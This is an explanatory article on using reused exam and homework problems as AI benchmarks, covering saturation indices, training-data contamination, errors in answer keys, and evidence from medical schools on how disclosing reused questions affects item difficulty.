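# Reused exam and homework problems as tests for AI models: saturation, contamination and what course material can still measure

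## Test items, training data and the two ways a benchmark fails

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Most of these models are language models, programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict what comes next and so can answer a question by continuing it. An item is one question from the set together with its correct answer. Many items also have a reference solution, a worked answer written by an instructor or the benchmark's curator, which a person or program uses to mark the response. As in a school exam, every model answers the same questions, and readers conclude from the scores that one model knows more physics than another.

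That conclusion goes beyond the table. Being able to answer 200 particular physics questions is of little use in itself, since their answers are already on file. The score matters as evidence of how the model would do on the many other questions that could have been in the set, and that inference can be wrong even when every answer was graded correctly.

### How a model gets its score

A program sends the items to the model one by one, collects the replies and marks them. The usual score is accuracy, the share of items the model gets right. The marking method depends on the form of the answer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, in which the program accepts a reply only if it matches a stored answer. GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems,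 applies exact matching to the final number only.

Multiple-choice questions appear in 40% of the benchmarks in that review, and they can be scored without the model writing anything. *CleanScore* (2026), a study of how to audit benchmarks, uses this method for ARC, a set of science questions. The program uses the model to compute how probable each option's text is as a continuation of the question, then counts the most probable option as the model's answer.

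Long answers need a judge, and in 17.1% of the benchmarks a second language model does at least some of the marking. It often uses a rubric, which describes levels of quality and what a reply must contain to reach each one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to check the model's marking against that of human markers on a sample of replies. It also recommends running each item several times, since a model's answer to the same question can vary between runs.

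### Where the training text comes from

The web is the largest source of training data. Common Crawl, a public web archive that grows by about 20 terabytes a month, made up over 80% of the training data for GPT-3 and LLaMA by weight, according to *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (Li, Guerin and Lin, 2023). Those models are old, but crawled text remains the base. Developers also pay for material such as news archives and books, and outsiders seldom learn exactly what a licence covers.

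After the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns from text, developers train it on worked examples of good answers, and then often on problems with checkable answers. In this last step, a form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and the training procedure makes whatever led to correct results more likely next time. Good exam problems suit this purpose very well because they have definite answers that somebody has already worked out.

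Test items can enter a model's training data at a late stage as well as an early one. The developers of Olmo 3, a language model, publish its training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported scores. The team have since fixed the error, which outsiders could not have found if the training data had been private.

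Exposure means that a test item was available where a developer or a student could have obtained it. Contamination means that the item, or a close version of it, is in a model's training data. An exam on a public web page is exposed from the day it is posted, but it is usually harder to tell whether it has contaminated a given model.

### Saturation and contamination

A benchmark saturates when it can no longer separate the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) presents a numerical index of saturation and sets two conditions for it. The top models' scores must be statistically indistinguishable, and they must be near the highest score that seems attainable. If five models all score about 30%, the first condition holds but the second probably does not. Akhtar and colleagues would call such a benchmark stagnated. It has plenty of headroom, meaning distance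 between the best score so far and the highest attainable, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again.

A benchmark can saturate without its items leaking into training data. Suppose a teacher writes 200 long multiplications, keeps them in a locked drawer, and tests five models on them once. The models get 199, 199, 198, 198 and 197 right. At that level, chance alone moves the gap between two equally good models by about two items from one set of 200 to another, so the scores don't give a meaningful ranking. They do show that all five models can multiply, which is enough if that is all the teacher wanted to know. Akhtar and colleagues likewise call saturation neutral in itself.

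A benchmark can also be contaminated without being saturated. Suppose two models are tested on 100 hard physics problems. Model A's training data contained 20 of the problems with their answers, and A gets all 20 right. It solves 30% of the other 80, which is 24 problems, for a total of 44. Model B had seen none of the problems and solves 40. On new problems, B would score about ten points higher than A. But the benchmark ranks A first, and because both scores are far below the maximum, it still appears to work.

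The two failures also need different remedies. Harder questions would spread out the scores on the teacher's test again but would do nothing about a leak. A secret second set of equally easy multiplications would be free of contamination but just as useless for ranking.

### Four degrees of contamination

"Contamination" covers cases that differ greatly in seriousness. In *DCR*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025) compare them to what a student might get hold of before a final exam: reworded questions, hints about the contents, the actual questions, or the questions with the answers. A slightly different division is more useful for course problems. An invented example is the problem "A block slides from rest down a frictionless slope from a height of 5 metres. How fast is it moving at the bottom?" The answer is 9.9 metres per second. A model's training data might contain any of the following.

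- The question alone, as on a problem sheet.
- The question with its answer, as on the solution sheet that goes up a week later.
- A paraphrase: a sledge sets off from the top of an icy hill, five metres above the field, and the reader must find its speed on reaching the field.
- Another problem of the same type: a roller-coaster car drops 12 metres, and the answer is 15.3.

The clearest problem arises when the training data contains a question together with its answer. The model can then produce "9.9" without doing any physics, so a correct reply is no evidence that it can solve another slope problem. *CleanScore* tested this deliberately on ARC by training a model on text in which each question was followed directly by the wording of its correct option, as it would be on a scraped question-and-answer page. The model then showed what the paper counts as 49 points of contamination. An earlier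 attempt with the same material in another layout had produced none, and the retry broke a stopping rule fixed in advance, so a strict reader may discount the result. Questions paired with their answers are also the most common form of contamination, at least on the older benchmarks. Li and colleagues searched Common Crawl for items from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and 3,399 of the 4,077 they found had the answer alongside.

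A leak does not always change a score. According to *SciLitLLM* (2024), OpenAI flagged 73% of the Advanced Placement US History exam as contaminated in its 2023 report on GPT-4, but found that removing those questions made a negligible difference to the result. The check looked for matching runs of 50 characters, so it could flag a question even if the answer was not in the training data. A model that could already answer a question would also score no higher for having been trained on it.

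Training on a benchmark's questions can raise a model's score even when there are no answers to copy. Xu and colleagues continued the training of several models on benchmark text, with and without the answers. On GSM8K, one very small model rose from 5.1% to 11.9% after training on the questions alone, but only to 9.6% when the answers were included. Another small model rose from 15.6% to about 30% or 31% in both cases. Memorised answers cannot explain the gains from questions alone. Familiarity with the test's wording and format seems the most likely cause, and a gain of that kind would not carry over to arithmetic in another setting.

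Training on paraphrased test items can raise a benchmark score as much as training on exact copies. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half the items of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and then tested it on both halves. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 87% or 88% after training on exact copies, and to between 86% and 88% after training on rewritten versions that kept the underlying problem. The half the model had never trained on gained as much as the other. Accuracy on TrueDetective, a related benchmark, stayed at around 28%, but this is a weak control because 28% is close to guessing. The effect of paraphrases appears to depend on the benchmark, since on ZebraLogic rewritten versions barely helped, and one heavily altered kind made the model worse.

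The word "contamination" fits less well when the training data contains other problems of the same type, rather than the test items themselves. A student who can solve a new problem on falling and sliding after practising on forty others has learned what the course was meant to teach. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives figures for both leaked test items and ordinary practice. A model trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% across six benchmarks. A similar amount of training that included three copies of all six benchmarks raised the average to 53.3%. Training on 1.2 million clean examples raised it to 61.2%, although the model trained on the leaked copies scored higher on two of the six. Both kinds of training raise the score, but after practice on clean examples the score is still as good a guide to performance on new problems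 as it was before.

The MuSR gain did carry over to new items, but only to items of the same narrow type. The score is therefore accurate as a measure of skill at MuSR puzzles but inflated as a measure of general reasoning, which is how most readers interpret it. A score misleads when readers infer a broader ability than the training could have produced. Practice on one type of problem makes the score misleading only about less similar tasks, whereas answers in the training data can make it misleading even about the next problem on the same sheet.

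Teachers can reuse problems in an exam if they tell students in advance. *Scalable Generation and Validation of Isomorphic Physics Problems with GenAI* (2026) describes midterm exams in a physics course of more than 220 students, where each of the seven problems was picked at random from a bank of near-identical ones. Students could practise on all the banks for one to three weeks beforehand and knew that the exam would draw on them. This doesn't make the exams void, because they measured whether students had learned to do problems of seven known types, and everyone involved knew that.

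### What a class reveals about an item

Teachers can also use exam results to learn about the questions. For example, a teacher could give a class of 100 students an exam that includes a pendulum question and a lens question, rank the students by total mark, and count how many in each part of the ranking got each question right.

| | Top 25 students | Middle 50 | Bottom 25 | Difficulty coefficient | Discrimination |
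|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum question | 22 | 33 | 7 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Lens question | 16 | 31 | 15 | 0.62 | 0.04 |

The difficulty coefficient is the share of test takers who answer correctly, here 62 out of 100 for both questions, so a higher coefficient means an easier item. Discrimination is how strongly success on one item goes with a high score on the whole exam. It can be computed simply by subtracting the success rate of the bottom quarter from that of the top quarter. For the pendulum question that is 22/25 minus 7/25, or 0.60. For the lens question it is 0.04, which means that strong students did hardly better than weak ones. Perhaps the diagram was ambiguous, or the marking scheme was wrong. The teacher would not have known to check from the difficulty coefficient, which is the same for both questions.

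The same arithmetic applies to models as well as students. On a saturated benchmark, the best models all get nearly every attainable item right, so hardly any item discriminates between them.

### The puzzle

Suppose the teacher sets the pendulum question every year for ten years, and graders read a thousand students' attempts. If the reference solution had a sign wrong, or the wording allowed two readings, someone with marks at stake would very probably have complained. A question written last month for a new benchmark has had no comparable scrutiny. *Classroom Final Exam* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues on these grounds that newly written items are prone to errors that years of use filter out of course material. Its benchmark, CFE-Bench, is built from problems that instructors had used repeatedly.

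They also took those problems from public course pages. A thousand students have left the room with the pendulum question in their memory or notes, and the solution has been posted every spring for the next class to study. Li and colleagues found 29.1% of MMLU's items in Common Crawl, and 45.8% of those in C-Eval, a Chinese test also compiled from academic exams. For Winogrande, whose items people wrote from scratch, the figure was 1.1%. Bean and colleagues accordingly advise benchmark builders to prefer new material to old. Each piece of advice is sound, but a builder cannot follow both, because the years of use that give people reason to trust a problem's answer also give that answer many chances to reach a model's training data.

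## How a benchmark loses its power to separate models

In February 2026 the best model on CFE-Bench answered 59.69% of its 449 problems correctly. Gao and colleagues call the benchmark unsaturated because the other 40% leaves plenty of room for improvement. But someone choosing between two leading models needs their scores to differ by more than luck. A benchmark can have either of these properties without the other.

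LiveBench, whose curators regularly update its questions, leaves models room to improve but does little to separate the best ones. When Akhtar and colleagues examined it, the best models scored about 79%, and the first and fifth were only 1.09 points apart. The reverse can happen on a very large test. If one model gets 99.0% of 50,000 questions right and another gets 98.5%, the first is almost certainly better at that kind of question, although neither has much room to improve.

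### The saturation index

The index that Akhtar and colleagues propose compares the gap between the first and fifth scores with the gap that chance could produce. A score would come out slightly differently if the curator had picked other questions of the same kind, and the standard error estimates by how much. For a score s on n questions, they calculate it as

SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n^α )

With α = 1, this is the textbook formula for a proportion. The paper's default is α = 0.5, which replaces the number of questions with its square root. The next steps combine the errors of the first score, s₁, and the fifth, s₅, then divide the gap by the result and convert it to a number between 0 and 1:

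SE(gap) = √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE(gap)

S = exp(−R²)

If the five scores are identical, R is 0 and S is 1. A gap of one standard error gives an S of 0.37, and a gap of two standard errors gives 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues label saturation "very low" below 0.01, "low" up to 0.3, "moderate" up to 0.7, "high" up to 0.9 and "very high" above that.

S depends very little on how close the scores are to 100%. The definition of saturation requires scores near the highest attainable, but Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as their estimate of that maximum, so the leading model always meets the condition. A high S can therefore mean either saturation or stagnation. LiveBench has an S of 0.99, which is classed as "very high", but Akhtar and colleagues comment that at 79% this looks like stagnation.

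### CFE-Bench on the index

CFE-Bench's fifth-best model scored 47.66%, so the gap is 0.1203. For the two scores, s(1 − s) is 0.2406 and 0.2495, which sum to 0.4901. Dividing that sum by the square root of 449, about 21.2, and taking the square root of the result gives a standard error of 0.152. R is then 0.791 and S is 0.53, in the middle of the "moderate" range.

The result depends heavily on α. The table below shows it for the three values Akhtar and colleagues tried, and adds MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems on which the first and fifth models scored 99.2% and 98.2%.

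| α | CFE-Bench's 449 questions count as | R for CFE-Bench | S for CFE-Bench | S for MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.97 (very high) | 1.00 (very high) |
| 0.5 | 21 | 0.79 | 0.53 (moderate) | 0.92 (very high) |
| 1 | 449 | 3.64 | 0.000002 (very low) | 0.14 (low) |

Setting α to 0.5 treats the leader as if it had answered about 13 of 21 questions correctly and the fifth model 10, a gap that could easily be luck. In fact they answered 268 and 214 of 449 correctly, and chance very rarely produces a gap of 54 questions. For judging whether the first model is better than the fifth, α = 1 is therefore more accurate, and it may even be too cautious. The models all answered the same problems and probably found many of the same ones hard, which makes the gap between them vary less than the formula implies. The runner-up answered 249 correctly, and its gap of 19 questions from the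 leader could be luck, since it is only about 1.3 standard errors.

MATH-500 shows why α = 1 doesn't work with these labels. Only five questions out of 500 separate first place from fifth, yet S is "low". Even if five models were equally good, luck alone would put the highest score about 2.3 standard errors above the lowest, counting the error of a single score. R would then be around 1.6 and S around 0.07, so the models would typically be labelled "low saturation". On a test the size of CFE-Bench, the default α would give them an S of about 0.88, or "high", which is far more sensible. Akhtar and colleagues also chose the default because some benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of items, and using the full count would shrink their standard errors to almost nothing.

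The index's ranking of benchmarks is therefore more trustworthy than its labels. When Akhtar and colleagues changed α from 0.5 to 1, the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept the same label. The label "moderate saturation" gives very little information about CFE-Bench. Its February scores clearly separated the first model from the fifth, but not from the second.

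### What the 60 benchmarks show

Akhtar and colleagues started with benchmarks that appeared in at least five of 61 reports from major developers, to focus on those people really use. They removed any that used images or lacked a usable leaderboard, then added others to fill gaps, such as benchmarks in languages other than English. Twenty-nine of the final 60 had high or very high saturation.

That number would be lower with α = 1, because raising α lowers S on any test with more than one question. It also includes benchmarks, such as LiveBench, that have stagnated well below 100%. It is safer to say that the published scores of the five best models were very close together on about half of these benchmarks.

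Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, but the trend was not statistically significant. Even among benchmarks up to two years old, 42.9% already had high or very high saturation, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old. Akhtar and colleagues still describe age as one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation, based on a regression that combines it with eight other kinds of property. The regression fits the data closely, with an R² of 0.88, but a close fit is easy to get with that many properties and only 60 benchmarks.

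The other consistent predictor was size, with larger benchmarks showing lower saturation. This is partly a real effect, since more questions give a finer measurement, and partly a result of the formula, which includes the number of questions, n. If CFE-Bench had four times as many problems and every model kept the same percentage score, S would fall from 0.53 to 0.29, and the label would change from "moderate" to "low".

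The finding on curation matters most for course problems, because instructors write them. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than those written by crowds of paid or volunteer contributors, and a few, such as the puzzle set ARC-AGI, still separated models after years of use. However, the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, so they may be more saturated because models have had longer to catch up with them, not because experts write more durable questions. Akhtar and colleagues say that expert sets did better at comparable ages too, but warn that age remains a confounder. Difficulty may be another, since people tend to hire experts when they want hard questions, so the advantage of expert curation is plausible but unproven.

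Akhtar and colleagues found similar saturation in public benchmarks and in private ones, whose test questions are hidden, and they reject the hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster. The study gives no evidence for that hypothesis, but it also gives almost no evidence against it, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of those four had been saturated, the result would have missed the usual 5% threshold. With 29 of the 60 benchmarks saturated, four picked at random would all be unsaturated about 6.5% of the time. Comparing the index values themselves, as the paper does, could reveal an extreme difference but would probably miss a moderate one.

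### Mastery and lost resolution

Top scores can bunch up near the maximum for two reasons. The models may all have mastered the task, as with the teacher's multiplications, or they may still differ in ways the test can't detect. Akhtar and colleagues regard the first as progress and the second as a reason to revise the test, but S is the same in both cases.

Stricter scoring can help to tell top models apart. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four similar ones. On single attempts, the five best models scored between 96% and 98%. When a model had to succeed consistently across a whole family, the same five scored between 80.5% and 92.4%.

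Part of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that gets each prompt right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would complete only about 89% of families of four. For separability, the spread matters more than the drop, and it grew from 2 points to about 12. S at the default setting falls from roughly 0.85 to roughly 0.5, even with only 136 families. The models already differed in reliability, but this was mostly not visible from single attempts.

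Scores can also level off because of faulty marking. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed had checks that rejected working solutions. Such errors cap scores below 100%. If 5% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong, a model that gets every problem right scores only 95%.

Curators often respond to saturation by deleting the easy questions, which can make a benchmark seem better at separating models than it is. Suppose the first model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, the fifth gets 880, and both get the 800 easiest right. Without those 800, the scores become 50% and 40%. The gap grows from 2 points to 10, and S falls from 0.94 to 0.75, but the gap is still a difference of 20 questions. Only new questions on which the models differ would add evidence.

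### Where the well-known benchmarks stand

MMLU, the multiple-choice test of academic subjects, is no longer useful for comparing leading models, the best of which already scored above 90% on it when Humanity's Last Exam appeared in 2025. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methods page of an independent testing company, now lists even MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten answer options, among its legacy tests. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, remained useful for longer. Its top five scores still ranged from 82.9% to 87.7% in late 2025, but in September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its main index as saturated.

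Humanity's Last Exam is less saturated. It has 2,500 questions on dozens of subjects, and its organisers accepted a question for review only if several leading models of the time failed it. This partly explains why early scores were under 10%. The best score is now 55.5%, by Claude Fable 5, on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, which leaves out questions with images.

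The top score on the full set is similar, at 54.80%, according to the *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard run by Scale Labs, one of the organisations behind the test. The next four models score between 44.52% and 46.50%, with margins of error of about 2 points each. S is 0.34, or "moderate", but nearly all of the spread comes from the leader. Without it, the next five models would give an S of 0.95. A single release can move a benchmark across most of the scale, which is a good reason to look at the scores before the index.

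HLE's curators released an updated version, HLE-Rolling, in September 2026, without waiting for the original to saturate. It has corrections and replaces some easy questions with harder ones, and is meant for use once models reach what Scale Labs calls the "noise ceiling" of the original. The next month Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions.

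Scores on FrontierMath rose much faster. The benchmark has 350 original problems in advanced mathematics, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. The chart in Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) covers the 300 problems in the first three of the benchmark's four tiers, and a model gets credit only for a correct final answer. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, reports in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* that the best score was 2.0% when forecasters began making their predictions for 2025 and 40.7% at the end of that year. Earlier in 2026 the best score was 50%, and Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reported that the FrontierMath team expected saturation in a year or two. By September it was 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's "AI wasn't overhyped.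 Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026).

If that figure covers the same 300 problems, a rival would have to score below about 90% before the difference was clearly more than chance. Some of the climb came from repairs to the test. The newsletter abvx describes corrections to FrontierMath's answers that moved the scores noticeably, many of them fixing lost signs and off-by-one errors. But most of the climb looks like mastery, because mathematicians also report using AI more in their research. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

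Epoch AI has since turned to problems that nobody has solved. In September it launched a set of 68 open questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, which models must prove or disprove. Course problems can't be unsolved, because an instructor has to know the answer before setting the question. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls tests obsolete if they are text-only, easy to grade, and solvable by a human expert within hours, and course problems fit that description. Among other changes, the paper suggests adding images, because models seem to reason less well about what they see. Kelly and colleagues found the same weakness in November, when 73% of the wrong answers on their test involved visual perception.

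About a third of CFE-Bench's problems depend on a diagram or other image, and the best score on those in February was 48.61%, against 64.92% on the text problems. The image problems will probably separate models for longer than the text problems. The text scores predate most of FrontierMath's rise to 94%, so much of the room for improvement that Gao and colleagues reported on those problems has probably gone.

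## What repeated classroom use does to a problem

When instructors keep reusing a problem, they correct its wording and answer, and students pass it on to the next class. Researchers in medical education have measured this sharing far more carefully than the corrections.

### The correction cycle

Suppose an instructor puts this question in a first-year physics exam: "A pendulum 2 metres long swings from rest at 60°. How fast is the bob moving at the lowest point?" The reference solution sets the potential energy the bob loses equal to the kinetic energy it gains, which gives a speed of 4.4 metres per second.

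A hundred students answer the question. A grader notices that about twenty of them got 2.3 metres per second with correct working. They had measured the 60° from the horizontal instead of the vertical, which the wording allows. Some of them complain when the marks come out. The instructor gives them the marks, adds "from the vertical" to the question, and sets it again next year. If nobody could repair the question, the instructor would drop it from the next exam.

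Some medical schools have formal rules for this. *Feedback, fairness, and validity* (Appelhaus, Werner and colleagues, 2022) describes the process at the Charité in Berlin, where at least two faculty members and a language specialist proofread new questions. Students can report flawed questions after the exam, and the Board of Examiners can then change the scoring. *Re-using questions in classroom-based assessment* (Joncas, St-Onge and colleagues, 2018) describes a Canadian medical school that vets its questions again after every use. The school counts a significantly modified question as new, which makes sense because an edit can introduce an error.

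Exam statistics help reviewers decide which items to check. The Medical Council of Canada's *Guidelines for the Development of Multiple-Choice Questions* (2010) list three figures for reviewing an existing item: its difficulty, its discrimination, and the distribution of responses across the options. If the key lists B but the right answer is D, the best students will tend to choose D, and the item's discrimination will be near zero or negative.

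*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) sorts bad items into four kinds: a wrong key, faulty grading, ambiguity, and a question that tests something other than what its author intended. Students in a large class with marks at stake are good at finding the first three. They also find missing data quickly, because a student who needs a spring constant that isn't on the page will raise a hand during the exam. They are much worse at exposing the fourth kind. If they can spot the right option because it is the longest, they don't complain, since the flaw earns them marks.

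### Errors that a class misses

Students have no reason to report an error that helps them, and they tend to share the mistakes of the instructor who taught them the subject. Suppose the pendulum question asks for the period of the swing instead. The standard first-year formula gives 2.84 seconds, but it holds only for small angles, and at 60° the true period is about 3.04 seconds. If the lecturer never mentioned the restriction, the good students will all write 2.84, and the question will separate them well from weaker students. The wrong answer could then stay in the key for decades, and a model that calculated the period correctly would lose the mark.

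A class can also fill gaps in a question without noticing them. Students know from the lectures to treat strings as massless and ignore air resistance. If the question doesn't state these assumptions, it is incomplete for anyone who finds it on a web page.

Very hard problems benefit less from repeated use. If three students in a hundred reach the reference answer, the instructor can't easily tell whether the problem is difficult or the key is wrong. Item statistics are also less reliable in small classes. In a class of 20, the top quarter is five students, so one careless slip among them changes the item's discrimination by 0.2. Graders usually check the final answer more closely than the steps, so a faulty step can remain in a reference solution for years if the final answer is right.

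### How many errors new items contain

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), whose questions were new when contributors submitted them, has a lot of errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of its physics questions and found that 16 had reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. The study dropped another 11 questions during labelling, some of them because more than one answer was defensible. One of these, about metal fatigue, required assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The answer key used ten million, but one million is equally standard, and in a course the lecturer would have told the class which to use.

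*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 items using outside experts, repeated attempts by models, and a final decision by the team's own reviewers. The team passed 668 items unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions changed only the worked solution, which isn't used in scoring, so 1,143 isn't a count of wrong answers.

The change in scores gives a better estimate of how many items had corrections that affected the results. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points on the full text-only set and 38.04 points on the items whose question or final answer had changed. If the whole gain came from those items, they make up about 26% of the set, and the results for most of the other models imply the same share. This is an upper estimate of the share with wrong answer keys, because some changes only repaired notation. The reviewers also consulted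 models' answers when choosing and repairing items, which may have biased the corrections towards answers that models tend to give.

Some of the revisions are debatable. One question concerned a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece, and asked how often pieces would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than always, because chips round numbers differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to always. An engineer could defend the original answer, and a dispute in class would probably have led the instructor to add "in theory" to the question.

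HLE's error rate is a poor guide to the error rate of new questions in general, because its organisers accepted only questions that leading models failed. A question with a wrong answer key passes that filter easily, since a correct answer counts as a failure. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models solve 80% of the sound ones. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 with wrong keys, so the error rate rises from 5% to 21%. The original HLE paper credits dozens of auditors at the company Scale AI, who had to find errors in a pool where the filter had already made them more common. Anyone who picks out the course problems that models get wrong will also end up with a higher share of wrong keys.

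GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, had no filter of this kind, and its error rate is lower but not negligible. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used 997 of its problems, 88 of which an earlier audit had labelled as ambiguous or as having a wrong answer in the key. Errors on that scale matter most on a saturated benchmark, where they can outnumber the leading models' real mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on the original GSM8K and second from the top on the corrected version.

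Truong and colleagues also found suspect items statistically, much as a teacher would with discrimination. Their program looks for items where the models that answer correctly tend to fail elsewhere in the test. It ranked the items in each of nine benchmarks by how suspicious they looked, and reviewers, most of them subject experts, examined the top 50 from each. In the best case, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real flaws. That percentage measures how well the program chose items for review, not the error rate of the whole benchmark. The method works best with results from 60 to 80 varied models, and even then it can't detect a wrong answer key that good models agree with.

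Many of the faults were in the marking. The team had a language model review the first 100 GSM8K problems, and people who checked its work judged about 30 of the problems invalid. About 28 of those were grading failures, such as accepting "$7" but rejecting "$7.00", which no human grader would do. Years of classroom use test a question together with the person who marks it, so they don't show that a program can mark it correctly.

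### Whether used items are cleaner

Exam questions have errors too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning in language models, rechecked every multiple-choice item that at most one model answered correctly. It found two wrong answer keys among 25 items in a high-school exam, and none among 48 items from an introductory college test and a doctoral exam. These numbers are small, and the check would miss any wrong key that two or more models had matched.

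*The Prevalence of Item Construction Flaws in Medical School Examinations* (2017) found a flaw in about one in five items at a large medical school. Nearly all the flaws were poor distractors, meaning wrong options that are too easy to rule out. These make an item easier to guess but leave its key correct, so the high flaw rate does not mean the exams were worse than GSM8K.

Other errors appear when somebody copies an exam into a benchmark. According to Truong and colleagues, some MMLU chemistry questions lost their correct answer when five options became four, and others refer to an earlier question that the benchmark leaves out. A Thai exam question asked how many nouns a passage contained, and the right answer, seven, was among the options. The scanning software apparently misread the Thai numeral for seven as the similar one for three, so the correct option disappeared. *JFinBench* (2026),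 which is built on Japanese financial certification exams, reports that its software treated numbered conditions in a question as answer options. The original questions may have had no errors, but their use in classrooms can't show whether the copies are correct.

*BenchMarker* (2026) comes close to comparing exam questions with newly written ones. It uses language models to check multiple-choice items against educators' rules for writing them. The models found two or more writing flaws in 43% of items from ARC, whose science questions come from school exams, and in 96% of items from CommonsenseQA, which crowd workers wrote. They also marked 38% of the ARC items as contaminated, against 6% for CommonsenseQA. We would expect this pattern if exam use both improves questions and exposes them. But the two sets also differ in subject and style, and most writing flaws don't make an answer wrong.

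None of these studies compares error rates in used and new items from the same course, and there may be no study that does. *Does Repetition of the Same Test Questions in Consecutive Years* (Panczyk, Zarzeka and colleagues, 2018) comes closest, with 132 cardiology questions for physiotherapy students in Warsaw. At first use, the 56 questions that examiners later reused did not differ in difficulty or discrimination from the 76 they used only once. So the examiners don't seem to have kept the statistically better questions, although a sample this small could hide a moderate difference. The comparison also doesn't measure how many answer keys were wrong. A proper test would have experts check the first and latest versions of the same problems without knowing which was which. Until somebody does that, it is reasonable to expect fewer ambiguities and wrong keys in problems that large classes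 have disputed, though some old problems may never have been disputed.

### Errors in experts' solutions

Models can now do some of the checking that students used to do over several years. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems collected from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and a computer, got 49 of the final answers right.

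The model's score looked lower at first because the team had marked several more answers wrong. The team then consulted the specialists and found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. Once the specialists corrected these, the model's answer was right in every case. The paper doesn't give the number, but even three such errors would be 6% of the set. An automated check after the final runs also found two problems with incompletely specified conventions, and the team widened the answer key to accept the choices the models had made.

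Many of the problems were variants of ones the contributors had already solved in published work, usually made by changing some parameters of a calculation from a recent paper. Many people may have read the original calculation, but nobody had checked the new version. Likewise, when a curator changes the numbers in a course problem to make it harder to recognise, the method and perhaps the wording stay the same, but the new answer needs checking.

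This kind of check costs under $3 a problem, which any curator can afford, and it reduces the advantage that old problems have over new ones. However, people usually investigate only when the model disagrees with the key. If the model makes the same mistake as the expert, the error stays in the key and the model's answer is marked correct. A class of a hundred students makes a wider variety of mistakes than one model does, and students can also say that a question confused them.

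### What reuse costs among students

The best evidence on leaks comes from a change of policy at the Charité. Until 2017 the school collected the papers after each exam and kept the answer keys private. From that autumn it let students take their papers home and put the keys online, but it kept reusing items. Appelhaus and colleagues analysed 10,148 item uses in 199 exams up to autumn 2019, with 23,507 participants. By the last term, previously disclosed items made up 48.4% of the exams.

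| Items | Mean difficulty coefficient | Change since own first use | Mean discrimination | Change since own first use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.66 | – | 0.20 | – |
| Reused, not disclosed | 0.71 | −0.01 | 0.21 | +0.03 |
| Reused, disclosed | 0.83 | +0.11 | 0.25 | +0.07 |

Students found the disclosed items easiest by a wide margin, but comparing them with new items exaggerates the effect of disclosure. Subtracting the changes from the later coefficients shows that both groups of reused items started at about 0.72, already easier than the 0.66 for new items. Perhaps the hardest questions drew complaints and were dropped from the item bank. Only about 0.11 of the 0.17 gap between disclosed and new items appeared after first use. This is still a large effect, since about two in five of the 28% of students who would otherwise have missed such an item now got it right.

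Reuse without disclosure had almost no effect on difficulty. Before 2017, students could only try to memorise questions during the exam, and apparently they didn't remember enough of them to help the next year's class.

More surprisingly, discrimination, measured here as the correlation between success on an item and the total mark, didn't fall. Appelhaus and colleagues suggest that stronger students may memorise more items, which would keep them ahead. Another possible explanation is that when nearly half of an exam comes from published papers, the total mark partly measures who has studied those papers. An old item could then correlate well with the total without giving examiners more information about students' medical knowledge.

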